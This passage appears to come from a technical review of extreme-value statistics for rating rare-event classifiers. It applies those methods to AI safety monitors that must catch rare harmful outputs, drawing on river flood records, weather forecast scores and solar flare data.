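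Finite-sample bounds do exist for the risk mentioned earlier that counts errors only on extreme inputs. Jalalzai, Clémençon and Sabourin (2018), in *On Binary Classification in Extreme Regions*, start from the observation that very large inputs contribute almost nothing to the overall error rate. A classifier trained to minimise overall error can therefore do badly on them without any visible effect. They measure instead

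L(t) = P(wrong label | size of X > t)

where X is the input, a list of numbers, and its size is its distance from the origin. Their target is the limit of this risk as t grows. Unlike R, this risk ignores severe outputs that follow from ordinary inputs.

Jalalzai and colleagues assume that the inputs of both classes are regularly varying with the same tail index. If one class had a heavier tail, nearly all very large inputs would belong to it, and always predicting that class would be optimal in the limit. They also assume that, far from the origin, the probability of each label converges to a continuous function of the input's direction. The best classifier in the limit therefore needs only the input's direction.

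Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each coordinate of the input by 1 ÷ (1 − its rank as a fraction), so that all coordinates have the same heavy tail.
2. Keep only the k largest inputs.
3. Train a classifier on the directions of those k inputs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the resulting classifier among the most extreme inputs exceeds the lowest possible error by at most

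[√(2(1 − τ) log(2/δ)) + C√(V log(1/δ))] ÷ √k + a term of order 1/k + model bias

Here τ is the fraction of inputs kept, and V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the family of candidate classifiers is. C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. Model bias is how far even the best classifier in the family falls short. The total sample size n barely matters, so Engelke and colleagues call k the effective sample size.

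All the experiments used k = 100. At 95% confidence, the first term alone is about 0.27, so the theorem guarantees little about their results. In one simulation, Jalalzai and colleagues drew four-dimensional inputs whose large values coincided more closely in one class than in the other. They used ten data sets, each with 10,000 training and 100,000 test cases. They trained random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers on the directions of the 100 largest inputs and compared them with ordinary versions trained on all the data. As they narrowed the test to the most extreme 30% of the large test inputs, the error of the ordinary versions rose and the direction-based ones did better. A second simulation, in which one class was a rotated copy of the other, led to the same conclusion.

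A real data set on where proteins sit in *E. coli* cells did too, but it is weak evidence about extremes. It has only 336 cases, and two thirds of them were used for training, so the 100 "largest" inputs were nearly half of the training set.

Clémençon and Sabourin report a later bound, with explicit constants, on the gap between measured and true error for every classifier in the family at once. For linear rules in four dimensions (V = 5) at 95% confidence, the bound is 1.2 for k = 100 extreme cases, which is too large to guarantee anything. It is about 0.145 for k = 10,000 and just below 0.05 for k = 100,000. For a single classifier chosen in advance, with an error rate of 20%, about 250 extreme cases are enough to estimate the error to within 0.05. The bound covers the worst case, so a developer may well need far fewer than 100,000. It is still safest to choose the monitor on one sample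 and estimate its risk on another.

### Extensions up to 2026

The 2018 theorem leaves out the error from replacing unknown distributions with ranks. *Concentration bounds for the empirical angular measure with statistical learning applications* (2021) includes it for sets of directions that stay away from the axes, and the leading error is still of order 1/√k. In a talk, Sabourin (2025) traced the work from classification to regression and then to the Lasso, a method that selects a few useful predictors from many. In their survey, Clémençon and Sabourin add guarantees for cross-validation and note that the same inequalities give guarantees for classifiers trained on severely imbalanced classes. *Out-of-Distribution generalization of quantile regression with heavy tailed inputs* (2026) extends the approach to predicting quantiles, with a penalty that avoids the need to guess an unknown bound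 on the predictor.

Most of this work still concerns extreme inputs. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (2026) is closer to the monitoring problem because it models the chance that the outcome is among the k largest. The model's squared prediction error shrinks in proportion to s log(p) ÷ k, where p is the number of available predictors and s is the number that matter. Accuracy again depends on the number of extreme outcomes, but the bound applies to the model's predictions, not to R.

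*Extreme Binary Classification* (Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen, 2026) addresses the case in which almost any miss is unacceptable. Suppose a developer has 100 harmful examples and sets the threshold just low enough to catch them all. The chance that the true miss rate is below 0.1% is then only about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% this way takes about 3,000 harmful examples. Standard methods of setting thresholds can't do better, because they rely only on the ranks of the observed scores.

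Gruffaz and colleagues lower the threshold further, by a margin estimated from the most extreme scores among the harmful examples. Their rule of thumb uses about √n of the n scores, so 100 harmful examples provide only 10. The method also needs the scores to have a light or bounded tail, because with a heavy tail the margin could be so wide that the classifier flags everything. The proof requires the tail to approach its limiting shape quickly, which rules out the log-normal distribution, and they describe their analysis as an optimistic scenario. On four real data sets, their method compared favourably with existing ones. An extrapolated miss rate seems useful for choosing a cautious threshold for a safety classifier, but it can't replace a measured miss rate.

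### Finding misses among unflagged outputs

The sample sizes above assume that a team labels outputs at random, but many teams review only the outputs their monitor flags. The monitor that catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs raises 100 alarms, so reviewers who see only flagged outputs find 60 hits, 40 false alarms and none of the 40 misses. They would estimate recall at 100% and the risk at 0.40, when the true values are 60% and 0.57.

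The standard remedy in survey statistics is to sample the silent outputs (those with no alarm) at a known rate and weight them accordingly. Here the team could label every flagged output and a random tenth of the rest, counting each labelled silent output ten times. On average it would get these numbers:

| Outcome | Labelled | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| False alarms | 40 | 1 | 40 |
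| Misses | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Correct silences | 9,986 | 10 | 99,860 |

The weighted risk is 80/140, or 0.57, which is correct. Without weights it would be 44/104, or 0.42.

The same weights correct for the labelled sample having too many harmful cases. Of the 10,090 labelled outputs, 64 (0.63%) are harmful. After weighting, the harmful share is 0.1%, the true base rate of 100 in 100,000.

More generally, each output's weight is one divided by its probability of being labelled. A team can therefore oversample suspicious conversations as much as it likes, provided it knows the probabilities and none of them is zero. Weighting can't correct a test set whose harmful examples the developers wrote themselves, because those examples had no probability of being sampled from traffic.

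The saving in labels comes at a cost in variance. Finding two misses instead of four would give a risk of 0.50, and finding six would give 0.63. If the team labels a share q of the silent outputs, sampling them adds approximately

(1 − R)² × misses × (1 − q) ÷ (q × N²)

to the variance of the estimated risk, where N is the number of relevant cases in all the traffic, here 140.

| Silent outputs labelled | Total labels | Misses found, on average | Standard error of the risk |
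|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 40 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 10 | 10,090 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,099 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Labelling a tenth of the silent outputs nearly triples the variance but cuts the work by 90%. Drawing 10,090 outputs at random from all traffic would be much worse, yielding only about 14 relevant cases and a standard error of 0.13. If the team labelled only 1 in 100 silent outputs, it would find no misses about two times in three and again report a risk of 0.40.

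The monitor's scores can help the team choose which silent outputs to label. Suppose 30 of the 40 misses are among the 5,000 silent outputs with the highest scores. The team could label all 5,000 and 1 in 20 of the rest, which takes slightly fewer labels than before and lowers the standard error from 0.07 to 0.06. It should still sample the low-scoring outputs, because they would include any harm that the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

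The weighting also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly label 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, they will report about 10 false misses among the 9,986 harmless outputs that the classifier correctly left unflagged. With a weight of 10, these count as 100 misses, and the estimated risk rises from 0.57 to 0.75. A second review of every apparent miss would remove most of this error with little extra work, because there are so few to check.

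Estimation becomes much harder at the base rate in the first section's example, where the working classifier misses 10 harmful outputs among nearly 10 million silent ones. A team that labelled 100,000 silent outputs at random would find no misses about 90% of the time. At 95% confidence, finding none is compatible with up to about 300 misses in the whole traffic, and therefore with a recall anywhere from 23% to 100%. The estimated risk would barely reflect this uncertainty, because it is 0.991 whether the classifier misses no harmful outputs or 300.

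## Simulations and river records: does the risk rank classifiers correctly?

The proofs describe how the risk behaves in the limit, but someone choosing between two classifiers needs to know whether it ranks the better one first in a finite sample. To check this, Legrand and colleagues first compared five kinds of classifier on data simulated from their own model, so they knew beforehand which should rank first. They then compared the same five on about fifty summers of river discharge in the Danube basin, where nobody knows the right ranking.

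### A simulation with a known answer

Each simulated case has a severity and four independent inputs. Two inputs follow Pareto distributions, with tail indices 3 and 2, and the other two follow exponential distributions. Severity is the input with index 3 plus independent Pareto noise with index 2, so the other three inputs don't help predict it. Because the noise has a heavier tail than the one useful input, every classifier has an extremal risk of 1, by the lemma on harm that cannot be predicted from the inputs.

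Legrand and colleagues drew 10,000 cases and set the level u at the 97th percentile of severity. They trained the classifiers on a random 70% of the cases, computed the risk on the other 3,000, and repeated this 50 times with new random splits. They compared:

- a linear classifier, which raises an alarm when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds the level, with weights chosen to minimise the risk itself
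- logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which drops inputs that contribute little
- a decision tree, which applies a sequence of simple cut-offs to the inputs
- a random forest, which takes a majority vote of many trees
- a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes.

The last four kept their standard training objectives, which were not designed for extremes. They also learn from yes-or-no labels, so Legrand and colleagues trained each one twice, once with labels at u and once at the lower level v.

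Without a lower level, all five risks were close to 1. With v at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 times u, the linear classifier had the lowest conditional risk, and the decision tree came second, far behind. The estimates became more scattered as v rose, because fewer cases counted. Legrand and colleagues considered 0.4 times u a reasonable compromise.

Legrand and colleagues also tested whether each rival's risk was higher than the linear classifier's. With v at 0.4u, the p-values were mostly below 0.05 for all four rivals, which supports the ranking. Without a lower level, they were mostly below 0.05 for logistic regression, above it for the tree and the forest, and mixed for the SVM. They read this as a sign that the tree, the forest and the SVM have lower risks than the linear classifier, but a large p-value in this test means only that the data don't show the rival to be worse.

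The 50 repetitions are also weaker evidence than they look, because they appear to reshuffle a single set of 10,000 cases. Any two test sets would then share about 900 of their 3,000 cases. The scatter across repetitions shows how much the result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with new data.

### How low the risk could go

The model is simple enough for us to work out the lowest possible plain risk. We can use it to check whether risks close to 1 mean that the five classifiers learned nothing, or that the plain risk is too blunt to be useful. If both Pareto distributions start at 1, the 97th percentile of severity is about 7.8. A forecaster who knew the model exactly would get the lowest plain risk by raising an alarm whenever the first input exceeded about 4.8. This rule has a risk of 0.86. It catches 16% of events, and about half its alarms are true.

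No classifier can therefore be expected to score below 0.86, and the scores to compare lie between 0.86 and 1. A tree or forest that learned the model perfectly but kept the usual probability cut-off of one half would flag inputs above about 6.4 and have a risk of 0.88. That is 0.02 worse than the best possible score, a difference smaller than the standard error of about 0.03 on a test set of 3,000 cases.

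The plain risk fails to separate good classifiers here partly because they differ so little and partly because the test set is small. The second problem is easy to fix in a simulation. With 3 million test cases, the standard error would be about 0.001, small enough for the plain risk to distinguish 0.86 from 0.88. A team with real traffic can't collect more cases so easily, which is the better argument for looking for another measure.

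### The counts for one decision tree

Legrand and colleagues published the counts at both levels for one of the decision trees, on a test set of 3,000 cases. The last column gives the plain risk for each level separately.

| Level | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Plain risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 12 | 0 | 66 | 2,922 | 0.846 |
| v = 0.4u | 646 | 213 | 662 | 1,479 | 0.575 |

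At the upper level, the tree raised 12 alarms, all of them correct, and missed 66 of 78 events. Its risk is 66 ÷ 78, or 0.846, which is slightly below the theoretical minimum. The difference is well within chance, since the standard error is 0.04. The tree was about as good as a classifier can be at this task, even though its risk looks poor on a scale where 1 means useless.

At the lower level, the tree missed 662 of 1,308 events, or 51%. The conditional risk excludes those missed events, some of which may also be events at u.

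The two rows don't show how many. If every case with a top alarm also had a lower alarm, the conditional risk is 1 − 12 ÷ S, where S is the number of events at u that drew at least a lower alarm. S could be anywhere from 12 to 78, so the conditional risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.846. To compute it, a team has to keep the alarms at both levels for each case, because totals for each level are not enough.

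Even the assumption that the alarms are nested may fail. A linear classifier with fixed weights always raises the lower alarm when it raises the top one, but a tree trained separately at each level may not. The formula would then discard any hit that lacked a lower alarm.

### Why the linear classifier comes first

The simulation favours the linear classifier by construction. Severity is a linear function of the first input plus noise, and the linear classifier is the only one of the five that Legrand and colleagues fitted by minimising their own risk. They say they expected it to win. A good measure should rank it first, and the conditional risk does, though perhaps partly because the linear classifier raises fewer lower alarms.

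Consider two rules that raise a top alarm in exactly the same cases, when the first input exceeds 6.8. The narrow rule is a linear classifier with a weight of about 1.15, so it raises a lower alarm at 0.4 times 6.8, or 2.72. The wide rule raises a lower alarm above 1.52, which makes its lower alarms as common as the published tree's. These values come from the simulation's formula, not from a sample:

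| | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at u | 11% | 11% |
| Precision at u | 100% | 100% |
| Recall at v | 12% | 51% |
| Precision at v | 100% | 72% |
| Events at u with no alarm at all | 77% | 54% |
| Plain risk at u | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Conditional risk | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The wide rule is a reasonable approximation of the published tree, which had 49% recall and 75% precision at v. The wide and narrow rules are the same classifier at level u, so the narrow rule's conditional risk is much lower only because of the excluded misses discussed earlier.

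Legrand and colleagues' linear classifier probably benefited in the same way. Their definition implies that it used one weight for both levels. If so, its expected conditional risk is about 0.51 when the weight minimises the conditional risk and about 0.67 when the weight minimises the plain risk. Both are well below the wide rule's 0.77. At level u, however, even the best linear rule has a plain risk of 0.86, only slightly below the wide rule's 0.89.

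The wide rule's lower alarm flags 28% of all cases, compared with 5% for the narrow rule's, so the wide rule isn't better for every team. The choice depends on what a team does with lower alarms and how burdensome they are.

The simulation is therefore good evidence that the conditional risk can distinguish between classifiers when the plain risk can't do so on a few thousand cases. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier with the lower conditional risk is better at catching events at u. A fairer test would match the number of alarms at both levels and include some models in which the linear classifier is wrong.

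### From river records to 428 cases

The river data come from gauging stations in the upper Danube basin, mostly in Bavaria. Asadi, Davison and Engelke (2015), in *Extremes on River Networks*, used daily discharges at 31 stations for June, July and August, when most of the region's major floods occur. Fifty summers with complete records gave them 4,600 days of data.

Neighbouring days are not independent, since one flood can last more than a week and reach downstream stations later than upstream ones. Asadi and colleagues therefore found the day with the most extreme discharge at any station, relative to that station's own record. They kept each station's highest value in the nine-day window around that day, deleted the window, and repeated the process until no full window remained. This left 428 cases, each with one peak per station. Mhalla, Chavez-Demoulin and Dupuis (2019), in *Causal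 mechanism of extreme river discharges in the upper Danube basin network*, got the same number with the same procedure, and Legrand and colleagues used their version.

Because the procedure runs until the calendar is nearly full, the windows cover about 84% of summer days, including many weeks of ordinary flow. Legrand and colleagues defined an event as a peak above the 85th percentile at station 1, the furthest downstream. About 64 of the 428 windows qualify, a little more than one per summer. These high waters are less severe than disasters and thousands of times more common than the 1-in-100,000 harms in the first section's example.

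The classifiers had to detect these events from the peaks at only two tributary stations, 23 and 24. All three peaks come from the same nine days, and the tributaries may peak after station 1. The exercise therefore tests how well the classifiers infer high water at station 1 from measurements elsewhere, not how well they forecast it.

Legrand and colleagues deliberately chose a hard version of the task. Stations 23 and 24 appear to belong to the group north of the Danube, on the rivers Regen and Naab. Mhalla and colleagues found no significant causal link between summer extremes there and those on the Danube. This didn't surprise them, because the big floods on the northern rivers come from snowmelt and rain in warm winters, while rain at the edge of the Alps causes the Danube's summer floods.

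Legrand and colleagues cite another difficulty: station 1 has a much heavier tail than the two tributaries. Earlier fits by Asadi and colleagues suggest the opposite. They estimated a shape parameter, the reciprocal of the tail index, for four groups of stations. It was 0.29 for the northern group and between 0.03 and 0.15 for the others, so the northern rivers have the heaviest tails. Legrand and colleagues may be using "heavier tail" to mean larger extremes in cubic metres per second, which station 1 has because it carries far more water than any tributary. But the theory uses the tail index, and a large river need not have a heavy tail.

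### Which classifier won on the Danube?

Legrand and colleagues again used 50 random splits. Each test set had 129 windows, of which about 20 were events at u and about 60 exceeded the lower level, v = 0.6u. In the main text, they conclude that logistic regression with a lasso penalty seems to do better than the other four classifiers. They find it reassuring that the ranking was the same with and without the lower level. They also warn against drawing general conclusions about lasso methods from one example.

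The results differ in an appendix to the same paper, where Legrand and colleagues test whether each rival has a higher risk than lasso logistic regression. They find that the linear classifier and the SVM do, but the tree and the forest don't, and they describe the lasso's risk as "comparable or higher" than that of the tree and the forest. They still conclude that the tests agree with the main results.

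The two passages are only weakly compatible. Lasso logistic regression may have had the lowest risk in a typical split, but the test couldn't confirm its lead over the tree and the forest. As in the simulation, the word "higher" goes too far because this test can't show that a rival is better. The safest reading is that three classifiers were too close to separate and two were probably worse. One of those two was the linear classifier, which had performed best in the simulation, so its advantage there evidently depended on data that suited it.

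With so few events, a close result was likely. If a test set has 25 windows with an event or an alarm and the risk is 0.5, the standard error is 0.10. If the lasso caught four events that the tree missed and the tree caught two that the lasso missed, the difference of two events would have a standard error of about 2.4. Fifty splits don't help much because they all draw on the same 64 high waters.

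Each training set also had only about 45 events. The classifiers were trained only on whether a window was an event, although the records contain the discharge at station 1. Baggio and Muzy (2026), in *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location*, compared yes-or-no classifiers with models that predict the full distribution of the quantity, using a toy model and French wind and rain records. The distribution models consistently did better for rare events, on scores that included the critical success index. They explain that a yes-or-no classifier learns mainly from the few cases above the threshold, while a distribution model learns from all cases. A model of station 1's discharge might therefore have beaten all five classifiers, and it would have produced nested alarms at every level automatically.

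Legrand and colleagues also tried an easier version, with all 30 other stations as possible inputs. For each station, they divided the number of times its discharge exceeded u by the number of events at station 1. Only stations 2, 13 and 30 had a ratio above zero. The linear classifier used only these three even when given all 30. The other classifiers had slightly lower risks with the three stations than with all 30.

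This suggests that a simple count can remove most irrelevant inputs, but the count depends on units. The zeros imply that it used raw discharges, because the main analysis rescaled the data so that every station's record peak equals 1, which would exceed u. In raw discharges, a small river can never reach station 1's level, however reliably it rises before or with the Danube. The count therefore favours large rivers over informative ones. Legrand and colleagues also selected the stations using the full data, including the cases later used for testing, which may have made the result look slightly better than it is.

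### The kind of tail dependence remains open

The case for the conditional risk depends on asymptotic independence, so it matters whether the river data have this property. Legrand and colleagues say they couldn't tell, and other analyses of the same records disagree about it.

Asadi and colleagues found strong dependence between the extremes of all 31 stations and judged asymptotic dependence appropriate. Mhalla and colleagues estimated, for each of the 465 pairs of stations, how often one station is extreme when the other is. Every estimate was positive, and they also assumed asymptotic dependence.

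A positive estimate at a finite level is only weak evidence that the limit is positive. About 43 windows at each station exceed the 90th percentile, and two stations exceeded it together in 25 windows on average, or 58% of the 43. The Gaussian monitor described earlier, with a correlation of 0.8, has a recall of 56% at the same level, but its recall tends to zero as the level rises.

In *Conditional Extremes with Graphical Models*, Farrell, Eastoe and Lee (2024) applied two diagnostics to the same 428 cases and got opposite results. Estimates of η, the coefficient of tail dependence, were between 0.5 and 1 for every pair of stations, which suggests that all the pairs are asymptotically independent. Estimates of the chance that one station is extreme given that the other is suggested that all the pairs are dependent. As the threshold rose, both measures fell for weakly related pairs and stayed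 close to 1 for strongly related ones. They conclude that the network is plausibly a mixture, in which stations on the same watercourse tend to be dependent and some of the others are not.

By that rule, stations 23 and 24 should be asymptotically dependent with station 1, because all the water in the network flows towards it. But the weak summer link between the northern rivers and the Danube suggests asymptotic independence. More careful analysis of the same windows is unlikely to show which is right, because telling an η of 0.9 from an η of 1 takes about 324 cases in the joint tail, and a typical pair of stations has 25.

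The stable ranking on the Danube therefore can't show whether the lower level was needed. If the stations are asymptotically dependent, the plain risk was adequate and the conditional risk only made the estimates noisier. If they are asymptotically independent, the plain risk still produced the same ranking at the 85th percentile.

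## Weather and solar flares: other scores tested on recorded extremes

The river records contained too few floods to show whether R(u) needs replacing at the extremes. Weather services have more data and have debated this question for longer. They still use the critical success index, which equals 1 − R(u), for many routine warnings, but have looked for alternatives to it for the rarest events.

### An index that falls to zero

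In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) worked out what happens to the common forecast scores as the base rate p falls. They assumed that the number of alarms per event settles at a constant β and that recall falls as a power of p:

recall ≈ κ × p^(1/η − 1)

Here κ is a constant and η is the coefficient of tail dependence. The critical success index behaves like recall ÷ (1 + β), so it tends to zero whenever η is below 1. This matches the later result that R is 1 for any asymptotically independent classifier. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues object that such scores create the false impression that no system can forecast rare events skilfully. In theory, recall could level off above zero, but they wrote that nobody had documented this for a weather forecasting system.

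Their remedy is the extreme dependency score (EDS):

EDS = 2 × log(p) ÷ log(hits ÷ all cases) − 1

Hits make up a share of about κ × p^(1/η) of all cases, and the logarithm of that share is roughly log(p) ÷ η when p is small. The score therefore tends to 2η − 1. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones, provided the random forecaster raises as many alarms as there are events.

They tried it on 6,266 Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, from 1998 to 2003. For comparison, they used a "persistence" forecast, which predicts that the next six hours will be like the last. They gave each forecast as many alarms as there were events. The EDS soon settled at about 0.65 for the Met Office and 0.35 for persistence, which correspond to η of about 0.83 and 0.68. If those scores held exactly, recall and the critical success index (CSI) would be as follows:

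| Share of periods that are events | Met Office recall | Met Office CSI | Persistence recall | Persistence CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 61% | 0.44 | 33% | 0.20 |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 0.23 | 11% | 0.06 |
| 1 in 500 | 27% | 0.15 | 5% | 0.03 |

Both indices fall towards zero, but the ratio of the Met Office score to the persistence score grows from about two to six. The index still ranks the two forecasts correctly at every level in the table. However, the Met Office forecast loses skill much more slowly, which is clear from the ratios between the scores but not from the differences.

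The EDS doesn't make scarce data more informative either. At 1 in 500, the record contains only about 12 events, and the score's standard error is about 0.10, using the formula given by Stephenson, Casati and colleagues.

Hewson kept the index but had forecasters report a "deterministic limit", which is how far ahead they can forecast a given rare event before misses and false alarms together equal hits (an index of 0.5). A monitor has no lead time, but its limit could be expressed as a base rate instead. If its recall and false-alarm rate stayed fixed, the working classifier from the first section would reach 0.5 at a base rate of about 1 in 800 and would make more errors than hits on rarer harms.

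### Scores that ignore false alarms, or need them

The decision tree from the earlier simulation had 12 hits, 66 misses and no false alarms in 3,000 cases. Its base rate is 78 ÷ 3,000 = 0.026 and its share of hits is 12 ÷ 3,000 = 0.004, so

EDS = 2 × log(0.026) ÷ log(0.004) − 1 = 0.32

with a standard error of about 0.06. The best possible rule for that simulation, with alarms matched to events, would score about 0.37 at the same level and one third in the limit, because η is 2/3 there. The tree's critical success index is only 0.15, so the EDS makes it much easier to see that the tree learned something.

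But the EDS uses only hits and misses, so a forecaster who always raises an alarm gets a perfect score of 1. *Verification of extreme weather events*, a memorandum of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), notes that the score encourages forecasters to predict an event too often. The score can also be too low for a classifier that raises too few alarms. At the lower level of the simulation, the same tree caught 49% of events and falsely flagged only 13% of the other cases, yet its EDS was 0.08.

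The score also changes when only the base rate does. Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, give the example of a system with a recall of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the share of events rises from 10% to 30%, its EDS falls from 0.59 to 0.34, although the system is no worse. (Its critical success index rises from 0.38 to 0.49.) They therefore replaced the base rate with the false-alarm rate F. Writing H for recall, their extremal dependence index is

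EDI = (log F − log H) ÷ (log F + log H)

A symmetric version, SEDI, adds terms in log(1 − F) and log(1 − H), which make no difference in the limit. When events are rare and there are as many alarms as events, F behaves like p, so both indices also tend to 2η − 1. In the example, neither index changes with the base rate.

Neither index works for the tree at the upper level, because it raised no false alarms, so F is zero and log F is minus infinity. The EDI approaches 1 as F approaches zero, so using that limit would give the tree a perfect score even though it missed 66 of 78 events. A single false alarm would reduce the EDI to 0.62, but would reduce the critical success index only from 0.154 to 0.152.

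Ferro and Stephenson recommend computing all these scores only after matching the number of alarms to the number of events. This prevents the breakdown because misses then equal false alarms, so only a perfect classifier has no false alarms. On a single test set, matching also makes recall determine the false-alarm rate, so the EDS, the EDI, the SEDI and the critical success index all rank classifiers in the same order. The newer scores are then useful mainly for comparing one classifier across levels of rarity.

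Without matching, the scores can rank monitors very differently. One of the two monitors compared earlier caught 99 of 100 harmful outputs with 10,000 false alarms, and the other caught 60 with 5,000. The second had the lower risk, 0.988 against 0.990, but in traffic of 10 million outputs the first would have the higher EDI, 0.997 against 0.874. Most safety teams would probably also prefer the first, but the EDI penalizes false alarms only lightly. Ten times as many false alarms would lower the working classifier's EDI only from 0.970 to 0.955.

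### Does counting alarms cure the forecaster's dilemma?

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues described earlier, a forecaster who always exaggerated scored better than an ideal one when the evaluators kept only the extreme outcomes. R(u) also leaves out most ordinary cases, but it keeps those that triggered an alarm, so exaggeration should worsen the score.

A model in Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, lets us check how much. Each day has a predictable part and an unpredictable part, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is their sum. The ideal forecaster predicts the first part exactly. The extremist adds 2.5 to it every day. Suppose that an event is an outcome in the top 5% and that each forecaster raises an alarm when the prediction exceeds the same level. Numerical integration gives:

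| Forecaster | Recall | Alarms per event | R(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 13% | 0.2 | 0.88 |
| Extremist | 99% | 11.4 | 0.91 |
| Either, with alarms matched to events | 40% | 1 | 0.75 |

An evaluator who looked only at days with an event would strongly prefer the extremist. R(u) ranks the ideal forecaster only slightly ahead of the extremist, even though the extremist raises an alarm on more than half of all days. Milder exaggeration also lowers the risk. If the ideal forecaster added about 0.68 to every prediction, alarms would be as frequent as events and the risk would fall from 0.88 to 0.75. Matching alarm rates solves the problem completely in this case, because adding a constant doesn't change which days rank highest. It wouldn't help against a forecaster who exaggerated more on some kinds of day than others, but that forecaster does rank the days differently.

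Taillardat and colleagues repeat the view that the only remedy is to use all available cases, but they show that this isn't always enough. They studied a standard score for forecasts that give a full probability distribution, weighted so that errors at high values count more, and proved that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can score almost as well as the true distribution. In their simulations, the ranking of the imperfect forecasters also changed as the weight moved towards the extremes, so a forecaster could choose a threshold that favours their own forecast.

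### Recent tests on rain, wind and heat

Zhao, Li and colleagues, in *An extension of the WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts*, applied 17 scores to global forecasts for 2020. They compared machine-learning models such as GraphCast and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. For GraphCast's rain forecasts five days ahead, four of the scores changed as follows when the event went from the wettest 20% of days to the wettest 1%:

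| Score | Wettest 20% | Wettest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| SEDI | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| ROC skill score | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Symmetric EDS | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 − Brier score | 0.81 | 0.98 |

For a yes-or-no forecast, the ROC skill score is recall minus the false-alarm rate, and 1 − Brier score is accuracy. The symmetric EDS equals the EDS when the number of alarms equals the number of events. If those numbers were equal here, the ROC skill scores would mean that recall fell from about 54% to 24% and the critical success index from about 0.37 to 0.13.

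Zhao and colleagues consider the symmetric EDS unsuitable because it didn't fall for rarer events, which are often harder to predict. But it is designed to measure how fast recall falls as events get rarer, so it can stay steady even when recall more than halves. Accuracy is the misleading score here, because it rises as the forecasts get worse at catching events.

The ranking of two forecasting systems also depended on the score. For heavy rain forecast ten days ahead, FuXi had a better Brier score than HRES but a worse ROC skill score (0.08 against 0.16 for the wettest 10% of days). FuXi's forecasts tend to be too smooth, so they miss more extremes but raise fewer false alarms, a trade-off that improves scores based on unweighted error.

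Changing the event threshold had a larger effect. For heat five days ahead, GraphCast had a ROC skill score of 0.70 and HRES 0.69 when the event was the warmest 20% of days. For the warmest 1%, GraphCast scored 0.29 and HRES 0.41. Anyone who chose GraphCast for its higher score on the warmest 20% would have picked the worse forecast for the warmest 1%.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023) found a similar reversal in *FuXi-Extreme*, which reports both kinds of score for rain and wind. By the critical success index, FuXi beat HRES on light and moderate rain but lost at 62.5 mm or more in six hours. By the SEDI, it won at the 90th and 95th percentiles of rain, tied at the 98th and lost at the 99.5th. The first score used fixed amounts of rain and the second used local percentiles, so the events were not identical, but FuXi's advantage disappeared at the extremes on both. FuXi-Extreme, a version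 with an added model that restores fine detail, had the best overall results on both scores.

In a very dry place, an "extreme" defined by a local percentile may be a trivial amount of rain. At one grid cell in the Sahara, Zhao and colleagues found ROC skill scores close to −1 for GraphCast and FuXi, apparently because the models kept predicting a little rain where hardly any falls. Similarly, the most severe 1% of outputs from a harmless service may contain no harm.

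These comparisons cover only one year, which contains few independent extremes. The "observed" rain came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physical model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the machine-learning forecasts. FuXi, for example, was trained on ERA5. A monitor could gain the same advantage if the same language model labelled both its training data and its test data.

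The rain and wind records in Baggio and Muzy bear on whether extremes are predictable at all. They found that getting the forecast distribution's mean and spread right mattered more than getting its exact shape. They take this to suggest that extreme wind and rain come mostly from predictable shifts of the whole distribution, not from rare surprises on ordinary days. If so, the theorem about noise with a heavier tail, under which every classifier has an R of 1, may describe these events poorly.

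### The best alarm, and a test on solar flares

All these scores compare existing forecasts, whereas Bobbia and Stoev start from the best possible forecast, which ranks inputs by the density ratio mentioned earlier. If an input x is r(x) times as common among events as among non-events, and p is the base rate of events, the probability of an event given x is p × r(x) ÷ (p × r(x) + 1 − p), which rises with r(x). Moving alarms from inputs with a higher ratio to equally common inputs with a lower one therefore reduces the expected number of hits.

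The best ranking can depend on the severity level to be exceeded. If severity is g(X) + σ(X) × noise, where g(X) is the predicted severity and σ(X) is the uncertainty, the best rule for level u ranks outputs by (g(X) − u) ÷ σ(X). For example, suppose one output has a predicted severity of 5 and an uncertainty of 1, and another has a predicted severity of 3 and an uncertainty of 3. The first is more likely to exceed levels below 6, but the second is more likely to exceed levels above 6. A monitor that ranks outputs only by predicted severity would always put the first one higher, which is the wrong order for the worst harms, those above level 6.

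The limiting precision with matched alarms, which Bobbia and Stoev try to maximise, is 0 for any set of Gaussian variables that doesn't determine the outcome exactly. It can be 1 if the outcome and the inputs are sums of the same heavy-tailed factors. A single factor then usually causes each extreme, and the pattern of the inputs shows which one, provided that each factor affects the inputs in different proportions.

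Since density ratios are hard to estimate, the method searches only among predictors that double when all the inputs double. This restriction can lower precision. In one constructed example, the inputs determine the outcome exactly, but the limiting precision of the best such predictor can be made arbitrarily low.

They tested the method on solar flares, bursts of X-rays from the Sun that can disrupt satellites and power grids. The inputs were five magnetic measurements of sunspot regions and the previous day's X-ray level. They trained on 1,941 days from 2010 to 2017 and tested on 2,018 days from 2017 to 2025. The main results use the true skill statistic (TSS), another name for recall minus the false-alarm rate:

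| Flare class | X-ray level (watts per square metre) | Highest TSS | Share of days with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | above 0.00001 | 0.66 | about 30% |
| X | above 0.0001 | 0.64 | about 40% |

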